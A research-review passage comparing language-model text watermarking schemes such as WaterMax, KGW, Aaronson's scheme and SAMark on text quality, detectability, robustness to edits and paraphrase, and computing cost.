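With 14 drafts per chunk and no beam search, WaterMax kept relative perplexity below 1.2 on Llama-2-7b-chat, even for texts of more than 100 chunks. The paper calls this setting virtually lossless. It also reports virtually no loss of perplexity on Llama-3-8b-Instruct at the recommended b = 6 with ten drafts.

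Perplexity, however, is a weak test of whether the distribution has changed. In Bahri and Wieting's experiments, greedy decoding lowered perplexity from 3.50 to 1.37, even though it removes all variety from the output. Beam search also favours predictable beginnings, so it could change the text a lot without raising perplexity.

Giboulot and Furon rejected language models as judges after trying three, each with about seven billion parameters, on invented stories. The judges disagreed about which watermark was best, and their average grades hardly changed as KGW's δ increased. Replacing 10% of the letters at random also had no effect on the grades. One story about "a chivWlrous knight" with "a thiFst foD SdventuFe" received 5 out of 5. Stronger judges may do better. In Bahri and Wieting's tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's preference for KGW text fell from 49.6% at δ = 0.5 to 26.0% at δ = 4.

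The WaterMax quality tests used fake news articles, short stories and reports on well-known books. A model can write these in many acceptable ways, so duplicate drafts are rare and a change of wording is harmless. Giboulot and Furon did not test code or short factual answers, where one continuation can have most of the probability and choosing another may introduce an error.

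## Detectability, robustness and cost compared

Giboulot and Furon compared WaterMax with KGW and Aaronson's scheme on three writing tasks from Mark My Words, a public test suite for text watermarks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 100 fake news articles, 100 reports on well-known books and 96 short stories, each at most 256 tokens long. Giboulot and Furon chose KGW and Aaronson's scheme because the suite's creators had found them to be the best of four schemes. They did not test SynthID-Text.

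WaterMax chose among ten drafts for each of 16 chunks, with beam search for the first four or six tokens of each draft. KGW ran at δ = 2 and δ = 3, with half the vocabulary green. All three schemes used a six-token hashing window and a false-positive rate of one in a million. The temperature ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 and could not be raised to help any scheme's watermark.

### Detection by temperature and model

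WaterMax's detectability was close to 1 at every temperature, as its formulas predict. Aaronson's scheme and WaterMax with six beam-search tokens both caused almost no loss in relative perplexity, but Aaronson's scheme reached high detectability only at high temperatures. KGW at δ = 3 raised perplexity much more than WaterMax did and was still far less detectable.

Temperature has little effect on WaterMax because the best of ten drafts scores about equally well as long as the drafts differ. But in Aaronson's scheme, the signal grows with the entropy of each token. Each nat of entropy raises a token's average score by roughly 0.75, depending on how the probability is spread. In a 256-token text, each nat of entropy per token therefore raises the average total by about 12 standard deviations of the unwatermarked total. The detection threshold for a one-in-a-million false-positive rate is about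 5.2 standard deviations above the unwatermarked mean.

This estimate fits the results Giboulot and Furon got when they repeated the experiment on two more models. They measured the entropy at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Average entropy per token (nats) | Estimated signal of Aaronson's scheme (threshold 5.2) | Reported detectability of Aaronson's scheme and KGW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.25 | 3.0 | Extremely low for both |
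| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.45 | 5.4 | In between |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.60 | 7.2 | Good for both |

WaterMax detected almost all watermarked texts on all three models. Its theoretical signal with 16 chunks is 6.2 standard deviations, above the detection threshold of 4.75. On Phi-3 it used 32 chunks instead of 16, which in theory raises the signal to 8.7.

WaterMax's advantage is therefore largest on models with little entropy. On Phi-3, Aaronson's scheme was also easy to detect, with almost no loss of quality, and it needed only one draft. If newer models are more predictable, as the SynthID-Text paper observed, the case for WaterMax is stronger, at least until the drafts start to come out the same.

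### Unequal computing budgets

In the comparison, WaterMax generated about ten times as many tokens as its rivals. Giboulot and Furon argue that their settings favoured KGW because they allowed it a greater loss of quality than WaterMax. But they did not test KGW with extra computation, which it could also have used.

When two continuations are equally likely at each step, KGW at δ = 2 makes 69% of tokens green, which gives a signal of about 6 standard deviations in a 256-token text. Choosing the greenest of ten such drafts for each of 16 chunks would add as much as 5.7 standard deviations if the drafts were independent. The combined signal would be nearly twice that of WaterMax, but KGW's changes to the token probabilities would still degrade the text.

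Giboulot and Furon note that WaterMax could choose among drafts from a modified sampler. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) suggest pairing WaterMax with their own token-level watermarks, designed for low-entropy text, but did not test the combination. The 2024 experiment shows that extra computation can improve detectability where entropy is low, but not that generating unmarked drafts is the best use of that computation.

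### Edited text

For the editing tests, Giboulot and Furon used the settings that reduced quality least: six beam-search tokens for WaterMax and δ = 2 for KGW. The edits included swapped words, misspellings, synonyms at several strengths, and translation into French or Russian and back.

At low temperatures, WaterMax was by far the most robust of the three schemes. Its robust detector withstood many more edits than its optimal detector, especially synonyms, misspellings and swaps. None of the schemes' watermarks survived re-translation, which changes most of the words and their order.

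At temperatures of 1.0 and above, Aaronson's scheme beat WaterMax on some of the edits. At 1.0 the model samples from its own unaltered probabilities, so the setting is not extreme. Giboulot and Furon attribute the result partly to the higher entropy and partly to the spread of p-values. Under Aaronson's scheme, some passages have exceptionally low p-values and can lose much of their signal before they cross the detection threshold. WaterMax's p-values cluster around their average. This helps on unedited text, where nearly every passage is detected, but once editing pushes the average past the threshold, most passages go undetected.

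### Tests of a closely related scheme

Bahri and Wieting's tests provide outside evidence on selection, although their scheme weights drafts by how often they occur and does not use beam search. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer 5,233 prompts and cut the answers to lengths between 25 and 250 tokens. Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unwatermarked one. A partial AUC covers only false-positive rates up to 1%. On both scales, 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect detection.

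The unwatermarked texts came from the same model, either by greedy decoding or by ordinary sampling.

| Scheme | AUC, against greedy text | Partial AUC, against greedy text | Partial AUC, against sampled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, 16 drafts of 50 tokens | 92.7 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| Selection, 16 drafts of 10 tokens | 97.8 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| Selection, 1,024 drafts of one token | 97.7 | 90.0 | 90.5 |
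| Aaronson's scheme, corrected for text length | 97.9 | 83.6 | 92.9 |
| KGW, δ = 2 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 82.5 |

Selection with 50-token chunks, which allows only five choices in a 250-token text, was clearly weaker than either rival. Ten-token chunks allow 25 choices and did about as well as the rivals overall. At low false-positive rates, they beat Aaronson's scheme when the unwatermarked texts were decoded greedily and lost to it when they were sampled. WaterMax's 16-token chunks should come closer to the ten-token result. Using normally distributed token scores, as WaterMax does, instead of uniform ones changed the figures for both chunk lengths by less than one point.

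On Gemma-7B-Instruct, whose output is more predictable than Mistral's, selecting among ten-token chunks gave a partial AUC of 75.0 against greedy text, compared with 70.9 for Aaronson's scheme and 63.0 for KGW. This supports the claim that selecting whole chunks helps most when entropy is low, though the comparison used a much less strict false-positive rate than one in a million.

The scheme had no clear advantage on edited text. After Bahri and Wieting replaced a random 10% of tokens in the Mistral texts, the partial AUC was 73.5 for the scheme with ten-token chunks, 73.2 for Aaronson's scheme and 77.4 for KGW. When Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrased the texts, all three scores fell to about 50.

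One-token drafts take little computation, because an operator with access to the model's probabilities can draw 1,024 candidate tokens from a single run of the model. In these tests, this worked about as well as writing 16 drafts of ten tokens, and on Gemma it was only two points behind. An operator would therefore need a model with very low entropy, such as Llama-2-7b-chat, to gain much from WaterMax's longer chunks. Customers who can request text from a model but cannot see its probabilities have a different reason to use longer chunks, since one-token drafts would require a separate request for every candidate.

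The rephrasing tests of WaterMax itself by Fernandez and colleagues, in which the watermark was only weakly detectable, were less favourable.

### Running time and busy servers

WaterMax generates about ten times as many tokens, but its measured slowdown was less than tenfold. In Giboulot and Furon's test on one Nvidia A100 GPU, WaterMax took about 30 minutes to generate the 296 texts, while KGW and Aaronson's scheme each took about 6 minutes. In a separate test on five texts, WaterMax took about twice as long to generate each chunk as the unwatermarked model took to generate the same number of tokens.

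WaterMax can generate the drafts of a chunk in parallel. A processor generating a single text has plenty of spare computing capacity for this, because it spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and ten drafts can share each read. The chunks themselves must be generated in sequence, because each one continues from the draft selected for the previous chunk.

WaterMax more than doubles the wait for the first words. The unwatermarked model took 0.021 seconds per token and could show each token immediately. With WaterMax, the user sees nothing until the first 16-token chunk is complete, which takes about two-thirds of a second. The rest of the text then arrives one chunk at a time.

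WaterMax would probably slow generation more than fivefold on a busy server. It took five times as long as KGW to generate ten times as many tokens, so the KGW run must have left at least half of the processor's capacity unused. A commercial provider would try to fill that capacity with other customers' requests.

Suppose a server is writing texts for 100 customers at once, which is its limit. If each text needs ten drafts, the server can handle only ten customers at a time, and the provider needs about ten times as much hardware to serve all 100. The server can process each prompt once and share the result among the drafts, so a short summary of a long document would take much less than ten times the computation. The provider could use fewer drafts at busy times, but the watermark would then be weaker when the server is producing the most text.

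### The cost of choosing whole sentences

Some later schemes use more computation than WaterMax. *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) selects whole sentences by their meaning. It samples up to 64 candidates for each sentence, and a separate model turns each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The scheme keeps candidates that fall on the required sides of two secret dividing lines, and favours those far from the lines because rewording is less likely to move them across.

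They measured the cost of several schemes on Mistral-Small-3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. SemStamp and PMark are earlier sentence-level watermarks.

| Scheme | Tokens generated per token kept | Seconds per token kept |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 1 | 0.037 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 0.039 |
| Aaronson's scheme | 1 | 0.279 |
| SAMark | 47.4 | 0.218 |
| PMark | 49.7 | 0.205 |
| SemStamp | 64.5 | 0.395 |

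The sentence-level schemes ran on different serving software from the others, so the two groups' times can't be compared fairly. Aaronson's scheme also seems to have been slow because of its implementation, since Giboulot and Furon found it as fast as KGW. Token counts are a better guide to the compute needed on a fully loaded server, and SAMark generates almost five times as many tokens as WaterMax.

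In return, SAMark resists paraphrasing. Huo and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite watermarked book summaries while avoiding the original words and phrases. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected 88% of the rewritten SAMark texts, compared with 34% for KGW and 10% for SynthID-Text. WaterMax was not in this test, but its scores depend on exact runs of tokens, most of which such a rewrite would destroy. An operator who can generate many drafts might therefore do better to choose among them by meaning. However, the test's false-positive rate of 1% is far too high for checking millions of human texts.

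### Selecting for quality or for a user's identity

*WaterSearch* applies selection to text that already carries a KGW watermark. For each chunk, Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025) have the model generate one unmarked draft and four KGW drafts, each with a different division into green and red tokens. They keep the draft that best combines similarity to the unmarked one with a high share of green tokens. The detector has no record of which division was used, so it tests all four for each chunk and corrects the p-value for the multiple tests.

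On ten tasks and three models, this selection raised average task scores by about 5.5 points over the same watermarks without it, with detection rates of about 95% or more. Most of the benefit may come from having several drafts. In a further test with five drafts per chunk, choosing among KGW drafts that all used the same division scored 15.7, compared with 16.4 for WaterSearch. Lin and colleagues found that computing requirements rose more slowly than the number of drafts, but the increase was noticeable for long prompts.

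*SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses selection to record which user requested a text. It scores each candidate sentence with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into recognisable features such as a topic or a style. The score is the share of this activity that falls on the sentence's most prominent features. Each user's key sets a target score for every sentence, and the generator keeps the candidate that comes closest. In texts of a fixed length, the detector identified the right user more than 90% of the time among 1,024 possible users and 75% among 8,192.

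Yu and colleagues report that KGW took 3.24 times as long as their scheme, even though theirs generated 50 candidates per sentence. They attribute this to optimised serving software that can generate candidates in parallel but has no efficient version of KGW, and acknowledge that some of the slower methods need less computation in theory. Their speed advantage would shrink if providers built token-level watermarks into the same software.

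Watermarks in predictable text remained hard to detect even with 50 candidates. On short Python programs, Yu and colleagues detected 50% of watermarked samples at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 32% for KGW. On English prose, their scheme detected almost all watermarked samples.

### Training a model to write the watermark

Giboulot and Furon suggest that distillation could remove the extra computation WaterMax needs to generate text. The operator would fine-tune a model on WaterMax's output until it wrote watermarked text without generating several drafts. They point to earlier work in which models learned other watermarks from examples, but leave testing this with WaterMax to future research.

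The recommended six-token window would make the watermark difficult for a model to learn from training data. Scores come from a hash function, so a model cannot infer the score of a six-token run it has not seen. It could memorise the scores of common phrases, but most six-token runs in a new text will not have appeared in its training data. A two-token window would be much easier to learn, but it gave a weak watermark in the original tests.

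Bahri and Wieting warn that an adversary could train a model to imitate a provider's watermark from examples of watermarked text. The adversary would need enough of this text but not the secret key, and could then produce text that the detector attributes to the provider.
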